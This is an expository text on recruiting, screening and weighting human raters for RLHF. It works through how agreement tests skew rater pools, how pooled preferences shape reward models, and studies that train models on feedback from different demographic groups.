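Stiennon and colleagues taught raters to judge summaries as the researchers did. The researchers first compared many summaries themselves, discussed their disagreements with a few early raters and wrote instructions. Recruits then did paid training on a shared set of comparisons, and for some comparisons they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Recruits stayed if they were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.

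The checks continued after training. Between 10 and 20% of each rater's comparisons came from a shared pool, which let the researchers measure agreement and show raters where they had differed from others. The researchers dismissed the weakest raters. They also included similar comparisons in most batches to see whether the raters' standards were drifting, and found little change.

Bai and colleagues trusted their workers more. They guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also be good judges of its replies, so they checked the workers' writing rather than their choices. They hoped that data from a varied crowd would be as valuable as a smaller, more carefully filtered dataset. This approach leaves room for raters who disagree with the researchers, but it favors fluent writers, much as AI-run interviews favor fluent speakers. Good writers also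 don't always check replies carefully, and Anthropic's workers often preferred replies with broken web links.

The two projects reported very different agreement rates. On one set of comparisons, Stiennon and colleagues' raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The margins of error are two and four points, so the difference doesn't show that the raters were more reliable. At Anthropic, workers and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

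The tasks were too different for these figures to show that Anthropic had worse raters. OpenAI's raters compared short summaries of the same post using a written list of priorities, and OpenAI had kept them on partly because they agreed with the researchers. Anthropic's workers chose between replies in open-ended conversations and mostly decided for themselves what "helpful" meant. They had also written the requests, so they knew what they wanted, whereas a researcher who read the conversation later had to guess.

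The Anthropic figure also comes from only about 320 examples. Bai and colleagues suspected these were unrepresentative, because the reward model was several points less accurate on them than on the full test set. The difficulty of the comparisons can also greatly affect agreement. In the summarization project, agreement with researchers ranged from about 65% for the least skilled raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most skilled on the easiest.

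Stiennon and colleagues also tried leaving out the data from raters with lower agreement, but this did not improve the reward model. They had already dismissed the weakest raters, so the experiment doesn't show that unscreened raters would have been good enough. It suggests that once raters are reasonably competent, removing those who agree least improves the quality of the data, but having less data offsets about as much as is gained.

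### How a test changes the pool

Suppose 200 people apply to rate answers for the budgeting assistant, 100 from each of two groups. On any comparison, members of group 1 choose the same answer as the researchers 80% of the time, and members of group 2 do so 70% of the time. The test has 50 comparisons, and recruits need 38 matches to pass. The chance of passing is:

P(pass) = sum over k from 38 to 50 of C(50, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(50 − k)

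Here p is the chance of matching the researchers on one comparison, k is the number of matches, and C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 50 comparisons match. The formula gives pass rates of 81.4% for group 1 and 22.3% for group 2, so a difference of ten percentage points in agreement turns an evenly split pool into one that is 79% group 1 and 21% group 2. If the groups prefer different answers, this also changes what a reward model learns, as in the earlier example of younger and older raters.

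Real tests can be stricter than this one. For GopherCite, raters had to agree with the researchers on at least 85% of an initial set of 20 comparisons. *Llama 2* (2023) describes a series of four tests. The third had 31 questions that involved grading or ranking answers, and candidates had to match the team's preferences on more than 26. Some of the people who compared answers may not have taken these tests. The same formula can be used to calculate how such cutoffs would affect the two groups.

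| Matches needed | Group 1 passes | Group 2 passes | Share of group 1 among those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 of 20 (as for GopherCite) | 41% | 11% | 79% |
| 38 of 50 | 81% | 22% | 79% |
| 27 of 31 (as for Llama 2) | 23% | 2% | 91% |
| 152 of 200 | 93% | 4% | 96% |

The last test has the same 76% cutoff as the 50-item test but has 200 items. Luck matters less in a longer test, so this one measures agreement more accurately, and it excludes almost everyone in group 2. Developers therefore can't fix this kind of skew by making the test more reliable.

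The calculation assumes that everyone in a group has the same chance of matching. In real groups that chance varies from person to person, so two groups' pass rates would usually be closer together. None of these projects published pass rates by demographic group, so we don't know whether their tests had such an effect.

### Does agreement measure care and skill?

Researchers who use such tests can reply that group 2 did worse because its members were less careful. This is sometimes true, especially if the developer has set a standard, but researchers also overlook things. In the summarization project, they agreed with one another on 65 to 80% of comparisons, depending on the difficulty, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Many of the original disagreements were probably oversights that researchers corrected when a colleague pointed them out, although they may also have given in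 to the colleague or settled on a common rule.

Two other results suggest that individual raters make random errors, which partly cancel out when a developer combines their choices. In part of the summarization data, a single rater agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, while the majority choice of three raters agreed 77% of the time. At Anthropic, the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers whose choices trained it did.

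Random slips are a weak reason to exclude anyone from a large pooled dataset. Measuring agreement with researchers is more useful for spotting habits that raters share, such as the preference for copied sentences among Scale's raters in 2019, so it seems to work better for checking the whole team than for screening individual raters.

More careful raters would still disagree sometimes. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites research in which people judged whether one sentence follows from another, a task that seems much more objective than judging advice. They kept disagreeing as researchers collected more ratings, and noise alone could not explain the disagreement. The researchers who set the test are an imperfect benchmark too, since they agreed with one another 73% of the time on summaries. A typical researcher would have narrowly missed a 75% cutoff based on a colleague's choices.

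Candidates to be GopherCite raters took an easy test of understanding and a test of agreement with the researchers. About 85% passed the first, which required at least three correct answers on four simple examples. Only 24 of the first 100 candidates passed the second. Some of the others probably understood the task but had different preferences. But the second test was also harder, as well as more subjective, and it required 85% agreement on each of three judgments: whether an answer was plausible, whether the quotation supported it, and which answer was better. Luck played a part too. According to the table, someone who matches the researchers 80% of the time would reach a single one of those cutoffs only 41% of the time.

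Developers can also screen raters by how much they agree with one another. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three statistical filters for detecting unreliable raters from their patterns of answers. It used the DICES safety ratings and a survey of Mechanical Turk workers because the original researchers had already identified careless participants in both, partly by other means. The filters often removed people who merely disagreed with other raters. They worked best when they removed fewer than 5% of raters, although the original researchers had classed 15% of the DICES raters and 19% of the survey participants as careless. Removing more people moved the average answer away from that of the careful participants.

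The filters failed partly because they were designed on the assumption that careless people answer at random. Most of the careless participants looked much like everyone else, and the ones who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. If "safe" is the most common answer, a person who clicks it every time will agree with others more often than a careful person with unusual views. Only two datasets met the study's requirements, neither contained preference comparisons, and the lists of careless participants may include mistakes. But the result is a good reason not to treat low agreement as proof of carelessness.

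### Telling mistakes from disagreement

*Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that preference data often have no correct answer to check against. A developer can still include some comparisons that have one. For the budgeting assistant, one of two answers might give the wrong total cost for a loan, so anyone who does the sum will reject it.

Such items could change the result of the 50-item test. Suppose 40 of its comparisons have a correct answer and the other ten are about how bluntly to advise someone. On average, both groups match the researchers on 33 of the 40, but group 1 matches them on seven of the other ten and group 2 on two. The average totals are 40 and 35, or 80% and 70%, as before, and group 1 still makes up about four-fifths of those who pass, even though the two groups are equally careful. If the developer scored only the 40 comparisons with a correct answer, both groups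 would pass at the same rate. The developer could use the other ten to record how recruits' views differ, without excluding anyone for their answers.

Where there is no correct answer, repeated items help distinguish careless recruits from those with different preferences. The developer shows a recruit the same comparison a week later, with the order of the answers reversed. Two recruits who each match the researchers 70% of the time get the same score on an agreement test, but they may differ in how often they repeat their own choices. A recruit who shares the researchers' preferences but slips at random on 30% of comparisons will give the same answer twice only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). One who prefers a different answer in 30% of cases will repeat nearly every choice.

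A rater who always picks the longer answer will also be consistent, so developers need to look for patterns in the choices too. *SessionIntentBench* (2025), a test of how well models understand online shoppers, rejected workers who overwhelmingly favored one answer whatever the question. One had chosen the first of four options in 287 of 368 cases. Workers can pass this check without agreeing with the researchers. It works well for preference comparisons if the software shuffles the answers, because a careful rater then has no reason to favor one position.

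Written reasons can show why two people disagree. GopherCite's raters had to explain each choice in at least seven words and say which parts of the answers had mattered. Suppose a recruit chooses an answer that gets the cost of a loan wrong. Writing that its figures looked right reveals a mistake, while writing that the other answer was correct but cruel to someone in debt reveals a difference in values. Recruits can get a chatbot to write their reasons, so this check works better alongside the others than alone.

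*PrivacyAlign* (2026), a project on how AI agents should handle personal information, combined several of these methods. Raters marked whether each of two actions leaked sensitive information or left out something relevant, chose the better action and explained why. The software warned them if they contradicted themselves. After they submitted their first judgments, it showed them a neutral, AI-written list of what each action contained, which made the comparison easier. When there was no clear majority, the researchers asked more people.

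Developers also have to decide what to do when raters disagree. *Omni-Reward* (2025) had a small group of PhD students compare models' outputs against written criteria, and removed 15% of the samples because the students could not reach a consensus. Like the filter for HelpSteer3-Preference, this can remove real differences of opinion along with mistakes.

*CEI* (2026), a test of whether models can read emotions in social situations, treated low agreement among raters as a reason to check their answers. It flagged raters who gave the same emotion for more than 80% of their scenarios, and a trained reviewer examined 47 of the 300 scenarios. When three raters had named three different emotions, the reviewer checked whether the emotions were all positive or all negative, and whether one rater seemed to have misread the scenario. A developer could review a sample of recruits' test answers in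 the same way, then retrain the people who had misread something and hire those who had read carefully and disagreed.

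## Sample size, weighting and pooling

In the screening example, a test turned two equal groups of applicants into a pool that was 79% one group and 21% the other. If everyone who passes does the same amount of work, the larger group also makes 79% of the comparisons. When a developer pools the comparisons, these shares can matter as much as what the raters prefer.

### How shares become scores

Take one pair of answers, A and B, that raters from two groups judge many times. Group 1 makes a share s₁ of the comparisons and chooses A at a rate p₁. Group 2 makes a share s₂ and chooses A at a rate p₂. If the reward model is free to give this pair whatever scores fit best, the gap between them is:

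r(A) − r(B) = logit(s₁p₁ + s₂p₂)

The logit of a rate x is ln(x / (1 − x)), the inverse of the sigmoid in the Bradley-Terry formula. With more groups, the sum has one term per group.

Suppose group 1 prefers A 70% of the time and group 2 prefers it only 20% of the time.

| Group 1's share | Group 2's share | Pooled rate for A | Gap | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 60% | +0.41 | A |
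| 60% | 40% | 50% | 0 | Neither |
| 50% | 50% | 45% | −0.20 | B |

As in the earlier example of younger and older raters, a change in who does the work is enough to reverse the result.

A real reward model is more constrained, because training on one pair also affects its scores for other answers. But Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, showed that training still pushes a single reward model toward this weighted average. They also tested one on the choices of two groups with different preferences, both simulated by GPT-4. When the groups were the same size, the reward model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70% of the time. This fell to 49%, about chance, when the first group was twice as large, and to 42% when it was ten times as large. Accuracy for the first group rose only from 67% to 72%. Real groups probably differ less than these simulated ones, so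 accuracy for a minority would usually fall less.

### From 60–40 to almost always

A pooled rate of 60% doesn't mean that the finished model gives answer A 60% of the time. Training pushes the model toward higher scores, and only the penalty for drifting from its starting point holds it back. If training runs until it reaches the best balance between the two, the result is:

odds of A over B after training = odds before training × e^(gap/β)

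Here β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model starts out equally likely to give either answer. With the gap of 0.41 and a β of 1, training leads it to give A 60% of the time, which matches the raters. With a β of 0.1, it gives A about 98% of the time. If the two groups had done equal shares of the work, training with a β of 0.1 would have led it to give A only 12% of the time.

Without any penalty, the model would always give the higher-scoring answer, even if only 51% of raters preferred it. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call this preference collapse. They also point out that the penalty makes the result depend on how likely the starting model was to give each answer. If that model had been four times as likely to give B, then with a β of 1 the trained model would give A 27% of the time, although most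 raters preferred it. Stopping training early weakens these effects but doesn't remove them.

Ferrara and colleagues produced a similar effect in an experiment with direct preference optimization. They signed each answer with a name and simulated 60 raters, most of whom leaned toward names that Americans associate with Black people, while a third leaned the other way. When two answers differed only in the name, the kind of name most raters favored won about two-thirds of the time. After training on these choices, a small model signed with such names 99% of the time, up from 52%.

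Xiao and colleagues replaced the usual penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that the model gives answers in the proportions the reward model implies. Their first version sometimes produced nonsense, such as repeating the word "thank", so they limited the method to answers the starting model found plausible. On one measure, the mismatch between the model's answers and the reward model's preferences then fell by 29% for a Llama model.

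Matching the proportions makes sense if people want variety, for instance in story ideas. It helps less with the loan question, because the model has no information about which users would prefer which answer. If 60% of users prefer A, giving everyone A means 60% get the answer they prefer, while giving A to a random 60% and B to the rest lowers that to 52% (0.6² + 0.4²). Asking users about their priorities would serve both groups better.

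### More than two answers

When a prompt has many possible answers, as most do, a pooled reward model can give its highest score to an answer that would lose a majority vote. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that such a model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that in effect scores each answer by how often people prefer it to each alternative, averaged over the alternatives. The proof covers anything that affects a rater's choice but is not given to the reward model, including who the rater is. It assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward model that can assign any scores.

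Suppose the loan question has three answers: A explains how to borrow, B suggests a smaller gift, and C advises refusing the brother. Sixty percent of the raters rank A first, B second and C third. The other 40% dislike debt and rank B first, C second and A third.

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (borrow) | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B (smaller gift) | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
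| C (refuse) | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest score, although 60% of the raters prefer A to B. This may be a good outcome, since B is nobody's last choice. But A would have won if the model had never produced answer C, so changing the set of answers can change the outcome even with the same raters.

Borda counts also give people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win. Paid raters rarely have a stake in the result, but companies whose models compete on a public voting site do.

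Comparisons also leave out how much a choice matters to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for college applicants, 80% of whose users come from high-income families. Most of these high-income users would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but some of the other users may never learn how they could afford college. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit to users from comparisons alone. A developer could ask raters how much each choice matters, but this would give more influence to people who have extreme views or exaggerate.

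### How many people the data represent

A developer that reports 120 raters may have data that reflect the tastes of far fewer. The survey statistician Leslie Kish devised a measure of this, the effective sample size:

effective number of raters = 1 / (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

Each w is one rater's share of the comparisons. If 120 raters make equal numbers of comparisons, the formula gives 120. Suppose instead that 20 raters make 80% of the comparisons, much as at one stage of Anthropic's project, and the other 100 make the rest. Each of the 20 then has a share of 4%, and each of the 100 has a share of 0.2%. The squares of these shares add up to 0.0324, so the 120 raters count as about 31.

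Suppose the developer wants to know what share of the population prefers cautious financial advice, and every rater always chooses according to that preference. The 95% margin of error for a rate p is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / effective number)

If the pooled rate is 60%, an effective sample size of 31 gives a margin of error of 17 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 77%. If the 120 raters had shared the work equally, the margin would be nine points, and the developer could be fairly confident that most people prefer caution.

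Both margins assume that the raters are a random sample of the population, which they almost never are. *balance* (2023), a paper on survey-weighting software, adds that Kish's measure assumes the weights are unrelated to the answers. If the 20 busiest raters work fast because they skim, and skimming leads them to prefer short responses, the pooled rate will have an error that the margin doesn't include.

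Asking the same people for more comparisons doesn't shrink the margin in this example, because each rater would only repeat a preference that the developer already knows. Most raters are less predictable, so further comparisons help a little. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives Kish's formula for this case:

design effect = 1 + ρ(B − 1)

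B is the number of comparisons per rater, and ρ is the share of the variation in choices that comes from differences between raters. Dividing the total number of comparisons by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent comparisons. The table assumes ρ is 0.1.

| Raters | Comparisons each | Total | Worth in independent comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 250 | 30,000 | 1,158 |
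| 120 | 500 | 60,000 | 1,179 |
| 240 | 250 | 60,000 | 2,317 |

Doubling the number of raters adds 1,159 to the last column, while doubling the work per rater adds only 21. With 120 raters, the figure can't exceed 1,200, however many comparisons each one makes. This limit applies to estimates of a general leaning, such as a preference for caution. More comparisons on new prompts still give the reward model training data on new subjects.

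More work from an existing rater is often cheaper, since the developer has already recruited and trained that person. *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) considers this trade-off for grouped data in general and suggests a pilot study to estimate how precise the results of each design would be. For a rater pool, the developer could have a few dozen people judge the same comparisons and estimate ρ from their choices.

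### Caps, quotas and weights

When a few raters make most of the comparisons, the simplest remedy is to cap how many each person contributes. Suppose 20 raters made 1,200 comparisons each and another 100 made 60 each. Keeping at most 300 per person would raise the effective number of raters from 31 to 67, but would discard 18,000 of the 30,000 comparisons. Setting the cap before collection starts avoids this waste, though the developer then has to find more raters.

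Alternatively, the developer can keep all the comparisons and give each rater the same total weight. This raises the effective number of raters to 120, but each comparison by one of the 100 less busy raters, including any mistaken one, then counts 20 times as much as one by a busy rater. Random mistakes in the 30,000 comparisons would average out only as well as in about 8,600 equally weighted ones.

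Neither method makes the pool resemble the population. A developer can do that by setting quotas or weighting the raters it has. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* tried both on PRISM. It trained one version of a Llama model on all 57,750 comparisons by 1,394 people, a second on the 5,737 comparisons by the quota panel of 145, and a third on everyone's comparisons, with each person weighted by their chance of being drawn for such a panel. GPT-5.2 then judged the models' answers by the principles written by Huang and colleagues' public panel. The quota version beat the first version 61.8% of the time, while the weighted version beat it only 52.0%.

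This result is weaker evidence for quotas than it looks, because the researchers also proved that the weights give the same training objective as the average over all the panels that could have been drawn. Representativeness alone therefore can't easily explain why one panel did so much better than the weights. The main comparison used only one panel, which may have been a lucky draw. The researchers also trained the panel's model on each comparison about ten times as often, although the ranking stayed the same when they shortened its training. Raters who made more comparisons had more influence on the unweighted model but not on the other two, so some of the benefit of using a panel or weights may have nothing to do with demographics. Only 56 of the panel's members were in the US, the country it was meant to match.

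Survey researchers usually weight people by dividing their group's share of the population by its share of the sample. In the two-group example, if the population is evenly split, comparisons by group 1 get a weight of 0.625 (0.5/0.8) and those by group 2 get 2.5 (0.5/0.2). The pooled rate for A falls from 60% to 45%, the same rate an evenly split sample would give. Weighting also makes the estimate less precise. If 96 raters from group 1 and 24 from group 2 each make the same number of comparisons, the weighted estimate is about as precise as one from 77 unweighted raters.

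Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested a form of weighting on 3,000 tweets. They simulated a population in which half the people were quicker to find a tweet offensive, but gave those people only a third of the labels. To correct this, they copied each of the underrepresented labels once. A model trained on the corrected data predicted the share of people who would be offended about as well as one trained on a balanced pool. The correction hardly changed the model's accuracy in deciding whether a tweet was offensive, because that depends only on which side of 50% the prediction falls. In RLHF, the answer that more than 50% of raters are predicted to prefer scores higher, so weighting changes the ranking mainly for pairs on which raters are almost evenly split.

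Weighting worked so well here partly because the simulated raters differed only in the trait that the researchers weighted by. Eckman and colleagues acknowledge that developers seldom know which traits affect people's choices, and that weighting requires accurate data on those traits for both the raters and the population. If age and race explain only a few percent of the variation in ratings, as in the calculations above, weighting by them does not adjust for most of the differences between people.

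Weighting also can't supply the views of people who were never recruited. If the invented budgeting project had recruited nobody over 55, weighting could not have represented that age group. The project recruited six, and weighting would multiply their choices by 14 (35% divided by 2.5%). Those six would then stand for 3.5 million adults, although, like older members of online panels, they may not be typical of their age group.

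### Keeping disagreement in the data

Machine-learning researchers typically make no such corrections, according to *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a course for survey researchers (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026). One obstacle is that projects often collect only about three labels per item, too few to represent a population. With a fixed budget, though, asking 30 people about each pair instead of three means covering a tenth as many pairs. A developer could compromise by asking many people about a small sample of contested prompts and one or two about everything else.

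Having several raters judge each pair helps only if the developer keeps their individual choices. Suppose three people judge each pair, 60% of the pool prefers A, and the developer records only the majority's choice. The data then favor A 65% of the time, and the gap in scores grows from 0.41 to 0.61 before training starts. Xu and colleagues urge developers to publish each rater's choices, as NVIDIA eventually did for HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset that originally contained only averages.

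Siththaranjan and colleagues found a way to detect disagreement without knowing who made each choice. Their reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer, and the range is wide where raters' choices conflict. They tested it on Anthropic's comparisons, which combine judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher on 25% of the prompts designed to provoke one. Using the low end of the new model's range as the score reduced this to 13%, and accuracy on helpfulness was only two points lower than the ordinary model's. The method doesn't depend on whether the conflict is between criteria, as it was here, or between groups of people.

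If the data show which rater made each choice, a developer can train several reward models. Chakraborty and colleagues start with two, assign each rater to the one that better predicts that person's choices, retrain each model on its assigned raters' choices, and repeat. This sorted all 60 simulated raters correctly after four rounds. Ferrara and colleagues had less success with a related method. Their 60 simulated raters belonged to three equal groups that agreed on some things and differed on others, as real raters probably do, but the method put at least 54 of them in one group.

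Even when a developer has several reward models, the language model still has to give one answer. Chakraborty and colleagues train the language model to raise the score of whichever group it currently serves worst. In one test, they compared this method with training on a single reward model, using data in which one group was ten times as large as the other. For the smaller group, GPT-4 judged their model's answers better than the original model's 60% of the time, compared with 45% for the model trained on a single reward model. The larger group did no worse (58% and 55%). The test had only 50 prompts, so the small differences mean little.

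Protecting the worst-off group can also give a few people a veto. If 99% of people find an answer acceptable and the other 1% detest it, the rule may choose a different answer that almost everyone finds mediocre. The result depends on whether the developer counts that 1% as a group. The rule also requires comparing scores between groups. Adding ten points to all of one group's scores leaves its predicted choices unchanged, so the developer can't tell from raters' comparisons alone which group is worst off. The developer has to choose a common baseline, such as how much each group prefers the new model to the old one.

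*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a rule that gives each group influence in proportion to its size and estimates the possible sizes from the comparisons alone. This protects minorities without giving them a veto. But like the method of Xiao and colleagues, it can't give different users the answers they prefer unless the model has some information about them.

### Deciding what counts as bias

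So far, the aim has been to represent the raters' preferences more faithfully. Sometimes a developer wants to remove a preference instead, such as a liking for long answers. Ferrara and colleagues do this by adding a term for each rater to the Bradley-Terry formula. When answer A has the trait in question and B doesn't, the formula becomes:

P(rater k prefers A to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B) + θₖ)

The term θₖ is rater k's bias toward the trait. Training estimates it along with the other parameters, so a long answer gets less credit when raters who like long answers prefer it.

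The comparisons show how the raters' biases differ, but not how large the biases are overall. Suppose two raters have biases of 1.0 and 0.4 toward long answers, and a long and a short answer are equally good. Each rater would make the same choices if their biases were 0.6 and 0 and the long answer were better by 0.4. More data from the same raters wouldn't settle which description is right. Someone has to decide how much of the shared preference is a bias, which Ferrara and colleagues call "a normative decision". By default, their method keeps the favored trait about as common as it was in the starting model, but a developer can set a different target.

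In the experiment with signatures, the method removed 81 to 95% of the shift toward the favored names. With MultiPref's real raters, it removed about half of the extra length that ordinary training added. A method that gives more weight to the groups a model serves worst removed at most 18% of the shift toward the favored names and none of the extra length. That method only addresses disagreement between groups, and these raters largely shared the bias. The new method removes only biases that the developer specifies. When Ferrara and colleagues specified one of the two biases in the signatures, the other remained.

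The method that removes a preference for certain names could also remove a preference for answers that put family before savings, if most raters for the budgeting assistant favored them. Few people would object to removing the first preference, but the developer would need a reason to call the second a bias, and can't get that reason from the raters' choices. Ferrara and colleagues recommend involving the people affected, who may not be among the raters.

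## Testing whether different raters produce a different model

Quotas and weights are worth the trouble only if the choice of raters noticeably changes the finished model. There are good arguments that it does. González Barman and colleagues, for instance, draw on the philosophy of science to argue that raters' backgrounds may significantly influence a model. But the size of that influence has to be measured, and few researchers have done so by training models on different people's feedback.

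### A fair test

To find out whether the recruitment channel matters for the budgeting assistant, a developer could send the same pairs of answers to workers on an open platform and to members of a panel. Both groups would follow the same instructions and make the same number of comparisons. The developer would train one reward model on each group's choices, starting from the same language model, and have both reward models predict the choices of new people from each group. The results might look like this:

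| Reward model trained on | Correct for new platform workers | Correct for new panel members |
|---|---|---|
| Platform workers | 70% | 64% |
| Panel members | 67% | 66% |

The effect of training appears within each column. Training on people from the same group improves predictions by three points for platform workers and by two for panel members. In the first row, accuracy falls by six points from platform workers to panel members, probably in part because panel members are harder to predict. Even the model trained on panel members does slightly better with platform workers.

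Gaps this small can easily arise by chance. With 1,000 choices to predict, each percentage has a margin of error of about three points, or more if a few people made most of the choices. Any two sets of people would also produce slightly different models. The developer should therefore pool all the raters, split them at random into two halves, and repeat the test several times. The channel matters only if the real split produces larger gaps than the random splits do.

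The developer should also train an assistant with each reward model, because a bias in a reward model doesn't always reach the finished model. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) studied an open reward model called Starling, which on average rated 99.4% of other countries more negatively than the United States. The chat model trained with it didn't seem to pick up this bias. Small differences between reward models can also grow during training, as when a 60% preference among raters becomes a 98% preference in the model. The most useful final step is to have new people from both groups compare the two assistants without knowing which is which.

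### InstructGPT's held-out raters

OpenAI ran part of this test on InstructGPT. It split its raters into five groups, trained a reward model on the choices of four, and tested how well the model predicted the choices of the fifth. It did this with each group held out in turn, using three random starting points. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by raters they had trained on and 69.6% of choices by raters they had not. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the reward models' advantage over guessing was about seven-eighths as large for new raters.

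OpenAI's second, unscreened group of raters produced none of the training data, but they preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the original raters did. The researchers concluded that the model was not simply overfitting to the original raters' preferences.

This conclusion is sound but narrow. With about 40 raters, each of the five groups had around eight people, and OpenAI did not report splitting them by age, country or supplier. The experiment therefore shows that the reward model depended only a little on which members of this team did the work, but not how a different kind of team would have affected it. If nearly everyone on OpenAI's team was young and had a degree, a preference shared by young graduates would have helped the reward model predict the fifth group's choices too.

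The unscreened raters came from the same suppliers, so they probably had similar backgrounds too. Their choices are some evidence that screening hadn't led the model to learn unusual preferences. But they were mostly choosing between models of very different quality. When someone asked GPT-3 what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it said the pumpkin would pull the cannonball in because "a pumpkin is a strong magnet". Raters with very different preferences could all reject that answer. A better test would have compared two good models that differed in, say, how bluntly they gave advice.

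### Training on women's or men's feedback

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) came closer to the fair test because they trained separate models on feedback from different groups. They recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany through Prolific. Each participant rated five answers from a pool of 1,761, all to prompts about gender. They rated each answer on a five-point scale for toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings. An uncensored model had written the answers, sometimes under instructions to respond as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy, so some were very offensive.

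People who rated the same answer gave different scores about 85% of the time, and some of the differences were related to the raters' gender, race or politics. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals. Americans and Germans did not differ significantly on any of the five traits.

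For each contrast, the researchers took equal numbers of ratings from the two groups. They trained seven language models on each set with direct preference optimization and used GPT-4o-mini to score the finished models' answers.

| Feedback from | Compared with feedback from | Trait | Difference in the finished models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals | Conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
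| White raters | Black raters | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

All three differences were statistically significant and ranged from three to five percentage points. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, so whether women or men gave the feedback mattered about one-seventh as much as whether the model received this training at all.

The differences also did not extend to the trait the models weren't trained on. Models trained on women's and men's toxicity ratings were about equally aware of emotions, and models trained on liberals' and conservatives' ratings of emotional awareness were about equally toxic. The same was true for White and Black raters. The two traits are related, since training on toxicity ratings alone also made models more emotionally aware, by 0.068, but this increase seems to have been similar whichever group gave the ratings.

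Black and conservative participants were more likely to call an answer emotionally aware, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower for emotional awareness, possibly because a model learns more from strict raters. Suppose one answer comforts the user and another lectures them. A strict rater calls only the first emotionally aware, so the model learns to prefer it, but it can't learn that from a generous rater who gives both a high score.

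GPT-4o-mini judged how emotionally aware the models were, and the standard it applied may be closer to some groups' ideas of emotional awareness than to others'. The table therefore doesn't show that Black or conservative raters want less emotionally aware models. Two human experts checked 50 of the judgments and agreed with 85% of them, but no new liberals or conservatives compared the finished models. The experiment shows that different raters can produce measurably different models, but not whether each group would prefer the model trained on its own feedback.

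It's also unclear how well the differences would hold up with other people from the same groups. Only 138 participants were Black, and they gave at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness. The researchers repeated the training on seven models, so the result is unlikely to be specific to one model. But all seven learned from the same people, and the researchers don't report a comparison with randomly split groups. The groups may also have differed in other ways. For example, Black participants were probably more likely than White participants to live in the US.

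### Rating scales and disagreement

Some technical decisions mattered more than the raters' gender. Ali and colleagues trained models on toxicity ratings from the same people but combined the ratings in five different ways.

| What the model trained on | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| One person's rating for each answer | −0.146 |
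| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Switching from the majority's rating to every rating lowered toxicity by a further 0.084, more than twice the gap between the women's and men's models. Having more data could explain part of the benefit, since each answer had about three ratings, but it can't explain all of it, because training on the average rating worked almost as well with only one rating per answer. An average also reflects the minority's view, which a majority vote discards. Training only on unanimous ratings did worst, probably in part because it left out most of the answers.

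The rating scale had a smaller effect. The five-point scale lowered toxicity by 0.242, a three-point version by 0.225 and a yes-or-no version by 0.198. However, participants used only the five-point scale. The researchers created the other two afterward by merging categories and, for the yes-or-no version, dropping neutral ratings. People who see only two options might answer differently.

All the participants came from Prolific and had good records there, so the study tests the effect of demographics within one recruitment channel. It also used prompts and answers that were likely to divide people. With ordinary requests, such as explaining a tax form, the differences between groups would probably be smaller.

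### Training on one person or on everyone

If raters' preferences differ a great deal, a model trained on one person's choices should suit that person much better than a model trained on everyone's. Kirk and colleagues tested this in *PRISM-X* by training two versions of a small Llama model on the original PRISM ratings. One learned from all participants' pooled ratings. The other also learned a short code for each participant, which adjusted its answers to that person's past choices.

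In September 2025, two years after the original study, 530 participants from 52 countries returned and each talked to four models side by side without knowing which was which: the pooled version, the individual version, the original Llama model, and a Llama model whose prompt described the participant.

| Model | Chosen after the first answer | Rating compared with the original model (100-point scale) |
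|---|---|---|
| Individual version | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled version | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Original model | 22.0% | – |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Both trained versions clearly beat the original model, but tailoring a model to each person added only about 1.5 points to its rating. The participants seem to have shared many preferences, which fits the small loss of accuracy when InstructGPT's reward models predicted the preferences of new raters. Another explanation, from Kirk and colleagues, is that people who care about different things also ask about different things. A model trained on pooled data can learn to answer religious questions the way people who ask them tend to like, so it is already partly tailored to them.

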